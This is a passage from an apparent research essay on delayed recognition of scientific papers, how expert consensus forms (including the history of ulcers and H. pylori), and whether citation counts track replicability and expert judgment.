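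The early shortfall is too small to detect in a single paper. If a comparable paper had 10 citations after five years and 30 after twenty, a gap-opening paper would have about 9.4 and 39.4. Some gap-opening papers also succeeded immediately. Sumio Iijima's 1991 report on carbon nanotubes received 602 citations within five years. The 1991 paper that introduced optical coherence tomography, a method of imaging tissue with light, fits the average pattern better, since the method took more than a decade to become standard in eye medicine.

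Evidence from team size is weaker. In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017; later version in *Nature*, 2019), Wu, Wang and Evans analysed more than 40 million journal articles. The average beauty coefficient of papers by one or two authors was four times that of papers by ten. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, so fewer researchers may have been ready to use their results straight away. But a simple average could exaggerate the effect of team size, because small teams were more common in earlier decades and older papers have had longer to reach a late peak.

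The same study is better known for finding that small teams produce more disruptive work, which later papers cite without citing its predecessors. That finding now looks doubtful, because Huang and Xie (2026) showed in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that the standard disruption score tends to fall as reference lists get longer, and that larger teams cite more references. When they equalised the reference lists, disruption rose with team size. They did not retest the citation delay, and the beauty coefficient does not use a paper's reference list, so whether that result holds remains an open question.

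Studies that measure novelty in other ways have found different results. *The Right Job and the Job Right* (2019) scored papers by how unusual their keyword combinations were and found that high novelty raised citations by more than 40%. In *Triadic Novelty* (2025), papers that introduced new topics gained no significant citation advantage within five years unless other researchers took up the topics, while two other kinds of novelty were associated with more citations over the same period. The early penalty found in two very large studies of new combinations therefore does not hold for every definition of novelty.

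### Testing the explanations

Missing tools explain some of the longest delays. In 1901 the statistician Karl Pearson published a paper on what became principal component analysis, a method of summarising many variables with a few. The calculations are laborious by hand, and the paper's citations rose sharply around 2002, after computers and large datasets had become common. William Hummers and Richard Offeman published a way of making graphite oxide in 1958. Its citations took off around 2007, three years after physicists isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Chemists can make a form of graphene from graphite oxide.

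Such cases are easy to explain in hindsight, but Ke and colleagues also found a broader pattern. The most delayed physics papers fall into a small number of topics, and papers on the same topic have very similar citation histories. If the main cause were an unknown author or a badly written paper, there would be little reason to expect papers on one topic to start gaining citations at the same time.

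There is also good evidence that some papers go uncited for years because their main audience is in another field. For about 80% of the top 1,000 sleeping beauties, at least three quarters of citations came from outside the paper's own discipline, a much higher share than for other papers. In 1977, for example, Wayne Zachary published a study of friendships in a karate club. It attracted little notice for decades, until network scientists began using its data to test methods of finding groups within networks. The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because the top 1,000 also have exceptionally high citation peaks, and any paper cited that often may need readers beyond its own field.

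Jian Wang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing all novel papers with non-novel ones. Highly novel papers had 95% higher odds of being among the most cited by other fields, but no significant advantage in their own. Citations from other fields also arrived more slowly. Papers of every kind received fewer citations from other fields than from their own in each of the first seven years, and more in each year after that.

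Distance cannot be the whole explanation, because highly novel papers were also less likely to be among the most cited in their own fields for the first seven years. After that, the difference disappeared. Distant audiences can sometimes be quick to cite novel work, too. *Technological impact of biomedical research* (2020) found that novel biomedical papers were first cited by a patent sooner than other papers were. One suggested reason is that novel papers cover less popular topics and so compete with fewer papers for inventors' attention.

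Work may be slow to gain citations in its own field because specialists resist it or because they need time to learn an unfamiliar method. Citation counts look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence of what scientists said and did, as in historical studies of how consensus forms.

An obscure venue may add to the delay. Jian Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers appeared in journals with impact factors about 17% lower than those of comparable papers. Garfield published his 1980 article in his own magazine, which the main databases cover poorly. In September 2025, Mir and Ausloos found 45 citations to the article in Scopus, 93 in Web of Science and 205 in Google Scholar, so some of its apparent neglect was due to missing data.

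Papers in famous journals can also be overlooked for years. The optical coherence tomography paper appeared in *Science*, and the 1935 paper by Einstein and colleagues appeared in *Physical Review*. Ke and colleagues also found that multidisciplinary journals, a category that includes *Nature* and *Science*, had the third-largest share of the top 0.1% of papers by beauty coefficient. This does not show that their papers are especially likely to be recognized late, because papers in prominent journals tend to reach higher citation peaks, which raise the coefficient.

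### Why late successes are a poor guide to neglected papers

Collections of sleeping beauties contain only papers that eventually became well cited. Researchers can use them to study what late successes have in common, but not to estimate how likely a neglected paper is to succeed, because that would require including the papers that stayed neglected. Ke and colleagues, for instance, left out 12.8 million of the 35.2 million papers in their database because nobody had cited them.

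Late recognition is common among highly cited physics papers, but an ignored paper is still very unlikely to receive it. In a 2025 conference poster, *Delayed Recognition of Novel Ideas*, Tao, Liu and colleagues studied 733,648 papers and found that 33% of the highly cited ones had faced a significant delay. Van Raan started from ignored papers instead and found that only 52 of 989,205, or about one in 19,000, were later cited often.

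The two figures are compatible because ignored papers vastly outnumber highly cited ones. Both also need some correction. Tao and colleagues measured delay with the beauty coefficient, which tends to be higher for highly cited papers because their citations peak higher. Van Raan counted only papers that took off in the two years immediately after a five-year silence, so the chance of ever taking off is higher than one in 19,000.

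In medicine, *The occurrence of ‘Sleeping Beauty’ publications in medical research* (van Raan and Winnink, 2019) used a looser definition that allowed a few early citations. A paper with no more than a few citations in its first five years had about a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a sleeping beauty. In both studies, the chance fell rapidly as the period with few or no citations grew longer.

Knowing that a neglected paper is novel may not improve its odds of later success much. Tao and colleagues found that 59% of highly delayed papers were novel, compared with 38% of those recognised immediately. Suppose, for illustration, that the same percentages applied to neglected papers that later succeed and those that never do. Learning that a paper was novel would raise its chance of success from one in 1,000 to about 1.5 in 1,000.

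The studies by Jian Wang and colleagues and by Kedrick and colleagues largely avoid the selection problem because they include novel papers that failed. But they describe novel papers in general, and a novel paper that is still uncited after five years probably has worse prospects than the average one because it has already missed the early success that many others had.

Every collection of papers that succeeded late also leaves out the important papers that nobody ever took up, and citation data cannot show how many of those exist. The odds above are a paper's chances of getting attention later, not its chances of being correct.

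## How does expert consensus form, and how late does it come?

Most experts accept a surprising claim only after independent evidence has built up, so consensus usually comes years after the first good reason to believe the claim. The length of the delay depends on when you start counting. For example, a bacterium causes most peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. An official American recommendation to treat these ulcers with antibiotics came twelve years after the bacterium was first cultured, but only one or two years after the most convincing trials.

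### How to date a consensus

Nobody announces when a field reaches consensus, and committees issue dated official statements at different stages of a debate. In 1957, a study group with members from the American Cancer Society and the National Cancer Institute concluded that cigarettes were, beyond reasonable doubt, a cause of lung cancer. The better-known report to the US Surgeon General followed seven years later. Alberg, Shopland and Cummings (2014), in *The 2014 Surgeon General's Report*, describe it as the culmination of that era's research.

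In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman proposed a way to detect consensus from citation patterns, without a committee. While researchers disagree about a question, their papers tend to fall into groups, with each paper citing mostly others in its own group. As the researchers come to agree, the groups merge. An algorithm can look for this change without anyone reading the papers.

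The measure is modularity, which compares the citations that stay inside camps with the number expected by chance:

Q = sum over all camps of [L/m − (d/2m)²]

Here m is the total number of citations, L is the number inside a camp, and d is the number its papers give plus the number they receive. Suppose two equal camps have 200 citations between them, so that d is 200 for each. If every citation stays inside a camp, L is 100 for each and Q is 2 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.5. If only 110 stay inside, Q is 0.05. *Clusters*, a set of course slides on the method, illustrates rivalry and consensus with networks that have these two scores.

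A single low score proves little, so the method tracks modularity over time to find a lasting fall. Shwed and Bearman (2012) describe three patterns in *Symmetry Is Beautiful*. Climate research followed a "spiral", in which scientists settled the main question quickly and moved on to new ones. Smoking research in the 1950s was "cyclical" and kept returning to the same question. Research on vaccines and autism was "flat" because scientists were responding to critics from outside the field whose objections had no bearing on the science.

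Comparing these curves with official statements shows that the statements don't reliably date consensus. According to adams and Light (2015), in *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes*, the first Surgeon General's report on smoking came before the literature had settled. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 1995 report came when agreement was close, and its 2007 report came well afterwards. A statement can also speed up the agreement it describes, which makes the two harder to separate.

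The date the citation method gives for consensus depends on which papers are included. When adams and Light applied the method to 19,430 publications from a search on same-sex parenting, modularity fell sharply from the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s and then stayed low. But the search had also picked up unrelated work on child development. When they kept only papers close to those cited in court briefs and a paediatricians' statement, the fall came later. They also had to read the most cited papers to learn what the field had agreed on, because a fall in modularity shows only that the camps have merged.

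In *Detecting Communities through Network Data* (2012), Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark object that Shwed and Bearman's method treats a lack of citations as disagreement and every citation as support. Two groups may ignore each other because they study different things, and researchers in a field may all cite a paper they reject. In the same-sex parenting literature, for example, several papers cite one dissenting study only to rebut it. Shwed and Bearman reply that sorting positive citations from negative ones would require expert judgement, which the method is designed to avoid. That is a fair defence of the method's purpose, but the error remains. The method is best at showing roughly when a division ended, and it can't show whether the winning side was right.

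### Ulcers and *Helicobacter pylori*

For most of the twentieth century, doctors blamed peptic ulcers on stomach acid, often with stress as a contributing cause. Some researchers had reported bacteria in the stomach, but the idea that bacteria caused ulcers had fallen out of favour by the 1950s. The usual explanation is a large study by the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer, who found no bacteria. However, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease and its relevance*, analysed papers from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already abandoned the hypothesis.

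Two Australians, the pathologist Robin Warren and the physician Barry Marshall, drew attention back to the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*.

| Year | Event | Years since first culture |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Warren notices curved bacteria in stomach samples | −3 |
| 1982 | Marshall and Warren grow the bacterium in culture | 0 |
| 1984 | They report in *The Lancet* that it is common in ulcer patients | 2 |
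| 1988 | Their double-blind trial links clearing the infection to fewer relapses | 6 |
| 1992–93 | Randomised trials in Houston and Vienna find large benefits from antibiotics | 10–11 |
| 1994 | A panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommends antibiotics | 12 |
| 2005 | Marshall and Warren win the Nobel Prize | 23 |

The 1984 report showed an association, which left open whether the bacteria caused ulcers or merely settled in damaged tissue. Many healthy people also carry the bacterium, and most never develop an ulcer. That year Marshall drank a culture of it and developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, rather than the ulcer mentioned in the title of Discover's *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer*. The experiment supported a link between the bacterium and gastritis but did not settle whether it caused ulcers.

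Only treatment trials could settle whether the bacteria caused ulcers. Acid-reducing drugs healed ulcers, but the ulcers usually came back, so researchers tested whether killing the bacteria would prevent relapse. In the 1988 trial, duodenal ulcers (those in the upper intestine) returned within a year in 84% of patients who were still infected and 21% of those who were not. This evidence was strong but imperfect, because it compared patients by whether treatment had cleared their infection, not by which treatment they had been randomly assigned. The Houston trial compared the randomised groups directly, and duodenal ulcers returned in 95% of patients who took only an acid-reducing drug and 12% of those who also took a combination of drugs that killed the bacteria. In the Vienna trial, the figures were 86% and 8%.

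By that reckoning, the official consensus came about a year after the last of these trials. Kimball Atwood, a doctor who reviewed the history in the *Skeptical Inquirer* in 2004, argues that the profession accepted the claim about as fast as the evidence allowed. *Discover* gives the harsher popular version, in which a medical elite did not want to hear that it was wrong. The dispute did become hostile. Walter Peterson, a gastroenterologist and one of the sceptics, told *Good Morning America* that Marshall called him and his colleagues the "Acid Mafia" and came across as a zealot.

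Both accounts can be right about different periods. Medical leaders changed their advice quickly once large randomised trials appeared, but those trials took a decade. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because researchers had to find a drug combination that killed the bacteria, recruit patients and follow them for a year or more. But existing beliefs also affect what evidence gets produced. Specialists who thought the idea absurd had no reason to run a trial, and companies selling acid-reducing drugs had little reason to pay for one.

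*Misinformation Groupthink* (2019) describes models of how scientific consensus forms. Each scientist in a network chooses between two theories, gathers data on the one that looks better and shares the results with colleagues. If one scientist tries the other theory and gets good results, others try it too, and eventually the whole network may switch. These simulated communities often reach the correct consensus, although social influence can prevent it. The delay depends on how long it takes for someone to test the unpopular theory.

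Published text also kept reflecting the old view after the experts had changed their minds. *Quantifying Evidence for Competing Biomedical Hypotheses using Large Language Models* reports a simple text-mining test of how strongly the medical literature associated ulcers with bacterial infection and with psychological stress. The association with infection did not become the stronger one until 2001, seven years after the American panel's decision. The database still contained decades of papers on stress, so counting papers would have dated the consensus much too late.

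### Does science wait for its leaders to die?

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. If this were generally true, consensus would lag behind evidence by much of a scientist's career.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of the idea in the life sciences. They started with 12,935 elite researchers and selected the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. For each paper that one of these stars published as last author (normally the head of the laboratory) in the five years before death, they collected papers on the same topic, matching them by title, abstract and subject keywords, without using citations or co-authorship. This gave 3,076 narrow subfields that had lost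 a star.

The comparison group was 31,142 subfields built in the same way around similar papers by stars who were still alive. The researchers measured how publishing changed after each death, then subtracted the change over the same period in the matched subfields. The difference is the effect of the death, assuming both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Their similar trends before the deaths support that assumption.

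After a star scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have, while everyone else published 8.6% more. The increase grew over time and, after five years, had offset the whole decline among collaborators. It was concentrated among papers that became highly cited. The next table shows this with the study's estimates for scientists who had never worked with the star.

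| Papers by non-collaborators, by long-run citations | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% (could be chance) |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

Most of the newcomers had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central topics but drew on different and more recent literature. Much of the growth came from papers that cited none of the star's work.

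Direct control by the stars can't explain the result, because in their last five years only three of the 452 sat on National Institutes of Health funding panels and another three edited journals. The increase was larger after the death of a more highly cited star (13%, against 4% for the rest), so Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders avoid competing with a famous figure. Outsiders also tended to enter less where the star's collaborators sat on funding panels or held much of the subfield's funding. These last comparisons are correlations, and some of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

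The study supports the claim that eminent people influence which ideas a field explores. It gives much less support to Planck's remark as he worded it, because most newcomers were not from a younger generation and their papers did not generally overturn what the field believed. The study also measured publications and citations, so it cannot show that the star was wrong or that anyone resisted a correct idea. As Azoulay and colleagues point out, direct tests have found little evidence that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary ideas. They suggest that scientists may have too much to lose by ignoring a major breakthrough, whereas status has more influence over the ordinary work between breakthroughs.

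### Slow turnover in large fields

A field's size may also affect how easily new work displaces old. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, and compared each field's list of its 50 most cited papers from one year to the next. The rank correlation between the two lists was about 0.25 in a field publishing 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in a field publishing 100,000.

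Citations were also more concentrated in large fields. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. In fields of that size, the most cited papers received, on average, as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1% received about 17% fewer.

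Chu and Evans propose two explanations. Readers who face too many papers may judge new work by how it relates to famous work, so authors cite famous papers to show where their own work fits. New ideas may also compete so intensely for attention that none of them spreads far. Among papers from 1980 that reached the top 0.1% of their field, the typical paper took nine years to get there in a small field and less than a year in the largest fields. A good paper in the largest fields therefore has little chance to win readers gradually.

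The cause of this pattern is less certain. Fields tend to grow as they mature, and a mature field may have a stable set of leading papers because it has settled its basic questions. Chu and Evans find that field size matters even after they adjust for time, but say they cannot rule out other explanations. Some of the stability is probably also statistical, since chance alone will reshuffle the ranking when leading papers receive only a few citations a year, and has less effect when the counts are larger. And because a list of top papers records attention, slow turnover doesn't necessarily mean that experts are slow to change their minds.

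### The growing wait for a Nobel Prize

Nobel Prizes come later still. Alfred Nobel asked in his will for the prizes to reward benefits conferred during the preceding year, but the committees soon learned to wait for confirmation. Santo Fortunato reported in *Nature* in 2014 that before 1940 only 11% of physics prizes, 15% of chemistry prizes and 24% of medicine prizes came more than twenty years after the discovery. Since 1985 the shares had been 60%, 52% and 45%.

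This trend is poor evidence that consensus is taking longer to form. Each prize can go to at most three people a year, while the number of scientists has grown enormously, so a queue would form even if every discovery were accepted immediately. For ulcers, 11 of the 23 years between the culturing of the bacterium and the prize came after the official consensus. The delay still matters to anyone who uses prizes to judge research, because the committees don't normally honour the dead, and some discoverers will die before they can win.

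### Is the delay reasonable?

The best defence of slow acceptance is that most radical claims are false. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 are true, and that a study detects a true claim 80% of the time and wrongly supports a false one 5% of the time. One study of each claim would then produce 16 correct positive results and 49 mistaken ones, so a claim with a positive result would have only a 25% chance of being true. If a second independent study also supported the claim, the chance would rise to 84%, and a third would raise it to 99%.

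Caution also delays the acceptance of true claims. By the same arithmetic, only about ten of the 20 true claims would pass all three tests at the first attempt, and the others would have to wait for someone to try again. The calculation depends heavily on the starting figure, which is invented here and hard to measure in practice, because people remember dissenters who were proved right much better than those who were wrong.

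Even the famous cases of vindication may be weaker than they look. Slate Star Codex's *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (2017) checked the first ten names on a popular list of scientists whose colleagues supposedly ridiculed them before they turned out to be right, and found the list unimpressive overall. One blogger's reading of ten cases isn't conclusive. But the list, like a collection of sleeping beauties, contains only successes, so it can't show how often a ridiculed idea turns out to be correct.

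Historians and sociologists, however, can point to delays that had little to do with checking. In the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's influential account, as summarised by Scientific American, believers in an old framework furiously resist new results that threaten it. The star-scientist study is evidence that status can discourage newcomers even when nobody deliberately tries to exclude them. Individual reviewers may also mark down unfamiliar proposals. Commercial interests can do more damage. According to an article in The Conversation, tobacco companies prolonged the debate about smoking for decades by funding publishable but biased studies. Such studies do not provide the independent checks that justify waiting.

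The right explanation for a particular delay depends on what people did during it. The delay was probably useful if sceptics were running trials, looking for errors and saying what would change their minds, but not if they were refusing to test the claim while citing the lack of tests as a reason to doubt it. The history of ulcers includes some of both.

It can be reasonable to act on a claim before experts agree on it, even while doubting it. A doctor in 1990 could reasonably have doubted that bacteria cause ulcers and still thought antibiotics worth trying in severe cases, because a short course is cheap and fairly safe, and the patients faced recurring ulcers and sometimes surgery. There is a better case for waiting for consensus when acting on a claim would be expensive or hard to reverse.

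### When is consensus evidence of truth?

Agreement among many experts is impressive only if they could have disagreed. Skeptic illustrates this with the old advertising claim that four out of five dentists recommend sugarless gum. The dentists have attended similar lectures, read the same studies and talked to each other, so they may share the same mistake.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n experts each make an estimate and the correlation between their errors is r, averaging them is only as accurate as averaging this many independent experts:

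n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

If the errors of 100 experts have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, their combined judgment is about as informative as that of 3.3 independent experts. Adding another 900 experts barely changes that number. A second body of evidence with different weaknesses would be much more informative than additional experts.

In *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller argues that agreement is good evidence when shared knowledge explains it better than alternatives such as common interests or social pressure. Miller gives three conditions for this. Several different kinds of evidence should appear to support the claim. The people who agree should come from varied social backgrounds, so that no single bias is likely to explain their agreement. They should also share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their terms, since otherwise the agreement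 may be only verbal.

The historian of science Naomi Oreskes argues in *Why Trust Science?* (2019) that a consensus deserves trust when a diverse community has reached it through open and sustained challenge, using evidence from more than one method. In *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022), the philosopher Peter Vickers argues that a claim is very likely to last if at least 95% of the relevant scientists would call it an established fact without hedging, and if their community is large, international and diverse.

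These conditions rule out some things that pass for consensus. The New Atlantis' *Manufacturing Consensus* argues that the supposed consensus on a natural origin for Covid never existed, although the public heard about it for more than a year. All three accounts require somebody to check what the experts think and why, so a confident announcement is not enough. The mid-century rejection of bacteria as a cause of ulcers also meets these conditions poorly. Researchers had largely dropped the idea before the study that supposedly refuted it, so their agreement reflected a loss of interest more than a successful test.

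The older belief that acid caused ulcers is a harder case. Specialists in many countries held it, and drugs that reduced acid did heal ulcers. The belief was partly right, because acid contributes to the damage, but specialists were wrong to assume that nothing else important was involved. Nobody seems to have asked them in 1980 whether they would call that assumption an established fact, so we cannot tell whether it would have passed Vickers's threshold. Even when a consensus is reliable about a claim that people tested, it can be wrong about a broader one they took for granted.

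*Cooperation, Creativity and Closure* models a research community as a network of people exchanging opinions. Whether the network settles a question at all depends heavily on how openly its members share what they know, and the answer it reaches can depend on the order of events. Two communities that start from the same position could therefore settle on different answers, even if both debate honestly. This is a reason to value later challenges from people who did not take part in the original debate.

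Meeting the philosophers' conditions takes time, because different methods have to produce results, critics need a chance to attack them, and researchers in other countries have to repeat the work. The conditions that make a consensus trustworthy therefore also delay it. Even a correct new claim will take years to meet them, and until then the lack of consensus is only weak evidence about whether the claim is true.

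## Do citation counts track validity once they have arrived?

In psychology and economics, where researchers have tested this most directly, citation counts mostly do not get better at separating sound findings from unsound ones as papers age, so lateness is not their only problem. Findings that fail to replicate have about as many citations as findings that hold up, or more, and they usually keep attracting citations after the failure becomes public.

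### Do findings that hold up get more citations?

A replication repeats a study, usually with new data, to see whether the result recurs. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, compared citation counts with the outcomes of three large replication projects. Their sample of 80 papers included 41 from psychology journals, 18 from economics journals and 21 social science papers from *Nature* and *Science*. A paper counted as replicated if the new study found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

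By the end of 2019, the papers that failed had on average 153 more citations than those that passed, or about 16 more a year. For comparison, a typical recent paper in the psychology journals received three to six citations a year, and one in *Nature* or *Science* about 40.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that editors and reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting. Suppose a journal receives 400 papers, 100 of each combination of interesting or dull and sound or unsound, and rejects only those that are both dull and unsound. All of the dull papers it publishes are sound, but only half of the interesting ones are, even though interest and soundness were unrelated among the submissions. If interesting papers also attract more citations, the most cited of the published papers will be less reliable on average. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy could not test this explanation because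 they had no data on rejected papers.

There are good reasons to doubt the size of the gap. It was largest in *Nature* and *Science*, where only eight papers failed to replicate, so a few heavily cited papers could change the average a lot. In psychology alone, the gap was small and could have been due to chance. The projects also usually repeated only one result per paper, and in economics they repeated the first result even if it wasn't the paper's main point. This probably hides differences more than it creates them, because misclassifying papers at random makes the two groups look more alike.

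*Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* (Dougherty and Horne, 2022) comes closest to an independent check. It used 190 replication attempts, mostly in psychology, of which 80 succeeded. More highly cited papers were slightly more likely to replicate, but the data favoured no relationship by 13 to 1. Papers in journals with higher impact factors replicated less often, though the evidence was too weak to rule out chance. The two studies are not fully independent because they share some psychology replications. Together they give little reason to think that highly cited work is less likely to replicate, and even less reason to think that it is more likely to.

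Dougherty and Horne also looked at careless reporting, using 667,208 statistical tests that software had recalculated from 45,144 articles. About 13% of the articles contained an error that changed whether a result counted as significant. These articles had 52 citations on average, compared with 47 for the rest, but citations did not predict the error rate after adjustment for field, year and other differences. The error rate did fall as journal impact factor rose, from about four per 100 tests in the lowest-ranked journals to just under two in the highest, and nearly all of the drop came below an impact factor of 2.

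By contrast, reproducible work is cited more in systems biology, where researchers build mathematical models of living systems. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* reports that models from 2013 to 2020 had about 30% more citations if others could reproduce their results. Reproducing a model usually means getting the published output from the published description, which is an easier test than a new experiment. Reproducibility may also cause some of the extra citations, because other researchers can build on a model that runs.

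### The SCORE results

The largest recent set of replications comes from SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to assess the credibility of social and behavioural research. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals. A typical replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting the original effect if it was as large as reported.

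About half of the papers replicated (49.3%), as did 55.1% of the claims when counted individually. Rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but the education figure comes from only 13 papers, and the differences between disciplines could be due to chance. The median effect size, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

These rates depend on what counts as a successful replication. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions and got success rates from 29% to 75%. They also warn against treating replication as the same thing as validity. A replication can miss a real effect because some detail of the setting mattered. It can also succeed when the original conclusion is wrong, if both studies use the same faulty measure.

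Only about half of the papers in Tyner and colleagues' sample passed, even though they came from relatively prominent journals, so publication in a well-known journal is a weak guarantee. The study did not test whether citations or journal rank predicted success. A companion preprint by Abatayo and 85 co-authors, *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, compared several kinds of repeatability with other possible signs of credibility. Ignoring direction, the correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.55, with a median of 0.08, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* concludes that a widely applicable shortcut to judging validity is unlikely to exist.

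### What happens after a failed replication or a retraction?

Citations made before anyone has checked a finding can't reflect the result. A fairer test of whether citations track validity is whether researchers stop citing a finding after it fails the check. In psychology, they cite it slightly less, and few of those who still cite it mention the failure.

In *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, von Hippel (2022) tracked citations to 98 psychology articles from 2008 whose replications appeared together in 2015. A failed replication lowered an article's later citations by 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, a difference that could have been chance. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited its replication. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy checked about 2,000 papers that cited a finding after it had failed to replicate, and 12% acknowledged the failure or other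 conflicting evidence.

Hardwicke and colleagues (2021), in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, chose four prominent cases where the correction should have been hardest to miss, because many laboratories had jointly produced a result that strongly contradicted the original finding. Favourable citations then fell slightly and unfavourable ones rose slightly, but most articles that cited the original ignored the replication. Some authors who cited both still cited the original favourably, and about half of those explicitly defended it. Defending the original is legitimate, since a failed replication can be wrong, but readers can't judge the disagreement if an article leaves the replication out.

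*Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) provides the strongest evidence that a failed replication affects a paper's later citations. The researchers studied 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate, and used each paper's earlier citation trend to estimate how many citations it would otherwise have received. The predicted average after the failure was 20.8 citations a year, 14% below the 24.1 predicted without it, and the shortfall grew with time. The immediate drop disappeared in one of their alternative models, but the growing shortfall appeared in all of them. They could not separate the effect of the failed replication from that of other criticism published around the same time.

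In *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, Coupé and Reed (2022) found no citation penalty for economics studies with negative replications. They began with 204 replicated studies, 54% of which the replicators said were wrong, and matched as many as they could with unreplicated papers that had similar year-by-year citation histories. For a study that received 2, 5 and 8 citations in three successive years, a paper with 2, 6 and 7 is a better match than one with 1, 4 and 10. All three total 15, but the yearly differences add up to 2 for the first candidate and 4 for the second.

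Retraction has a much larger effect. The next table compares it with the replication studies, using two estimates for biomedical papers that Coupé and Reed report.

| Study | Event | Change in later yearly citations |
|---|---|---|
| Von Hippel | Failed replication, psychology | −5% to −9% (could be chance) |
| Clark and colleagues | Failed replication, psychology | −14% |
| Coupé and Reed | Failed replication, economics | No penalty found |
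| Furman and colleagues | Retraction, biomedicine | −65% |
| Azoulay and colleagues (2015) | Retraction, biomedicine | −69% |

A retraction also affects papers on related subjects, which Azoulay and colleagues found lost 5% to 10% of their yearly citations. Clancy explains in *Does Science Self-Correct?* that the loss was greatest when the retraction cast doubt on the findings themselves. Researchers therefore do respond to bad news about a paper when it is clear and official.

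One likely reason for the difference is visibility. A journal attaches a retraction notice to the paper, whereas a replication is a separate article that readers have to find. Von Hippel recommends that databases and search engines give replications higher priority and that journals require authors to cite them alongside the original. Retraction is also the more serious event. Journals reserve it for misconduct or errors that invalidate a paper, so they retract only a small part of the unsound literature.

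### Do lasting citations mark settled knowledge?

Perhaps these studies count the wrong citations. Leydesdorff and colleagues distinguish early citations from lasting ones, and so call it an "impact fallacy" to treat early impact as a measure of quality. Many claims at the front of a fast-moving field are temporary, but a few works become "concept symbols", which authors cite as shorthand for an idea the field has absorbed.

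A 2008 chemistry paper on iron-based superconductors followed the typical pattern of early citation. It received 353 citations in its first calendar year and 763 in 2010, after which the yearly number fell. Nearly three quarters of its 4,647 citations came in the first five years. By contrast, Bruno Latour's 1996 essay on actor-network theory (a way of studying how people and objects shape each other) attracted little notice for almost ten years after it appeared in a German sociology journal, then gained citations at an increasing rate.

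The two-year impact factors of the two leading American sociology journals counted only 1.9% and 2.7% of the citations those journals received in 2014. Late growth in citations is uncommon but not negligible, even in chemistry. Among 2,142 articles that the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* published in 1996, about 8.5% belonged to groups whose yearly citations were still rising after 15 years.

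This evidence shows when citations arrive, not whether the cited claims are right. The superconductor paper reported a real discovery, so a burst of early citations is not evidence that a paper is weak. Latour's essay sets out a way of looking at society, and no experiment could replicate it. A reference can become shorthand for an idea because the idea is correct, or because it is useful, provocative or easy to name.

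Another example from Leydesdorff and colleagues suggests when lasting citations are some evidence of validity. The ten works cited most in the biology journal *Gene* are all more than ten years old, and all are laboratory methods, tools or manuals. The most cited is Frederick Sanger's 1977 method of reading DNA sequences. A laboratory that uses a sequencing method soon finds out whether it works, so a faulty one would not stay in use for decades. Authors who mention a psychology finding in an introduction don't test it this way. Citations should therefore track validity more closely in fields where citing a work usually means using it, which would also fit the result from systems biology.

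### Why do citations agree better with expert panels for whole universities?

Citations agree with expert panels much more closely when researchers compare whole institutions than when they compare single papers. In the UK's 2014 Research Excellence Framework (REF), the correlation between citations and panel scores for single papers was about 0.2 to 0.4. Most earlier studies had compared whole departments and found correlations of 0.6 to 0.7 in fields suited to citation analysis. Traag and Waltman (2018) argue in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review in the UK* that the institutional comparison is the relevant one, because the REF exists to fund and rank institutions.

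Averaging explains much of the difference, because random errors cancel in a group of papers, as they do in citation forecasts. Suppose that citations and panel scores both reflect a paper's quality, each with its own random error. If an institution submits n papers, the correlation between its average citation score and its average panel score is

r = (B + w/n) / (B + (w + e)/n)

Here B is the variance in average quality between institutions, w is the variance in quality among papers from the same institution, and e is the variance of the random error in each measure. With invented values of B = 1, w = 5 and e = 14, the correlation for single papers is 6/20, or 0.30. It rises to 0.71 for averages of 30 papers and 0.88 for averages of 100, even though the individual scores are no more accurate.

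The correlation also depends on whether a study uses averages or totals. One study of seven fields, reviewed by Traag and Waltman, found correlations of 0.34 to 0.6 for averages and about 0.9 for totals. Large departments have more citations and more good papers simply because they publish more, so a high correlation between totals is weak evidence that citations track quality.

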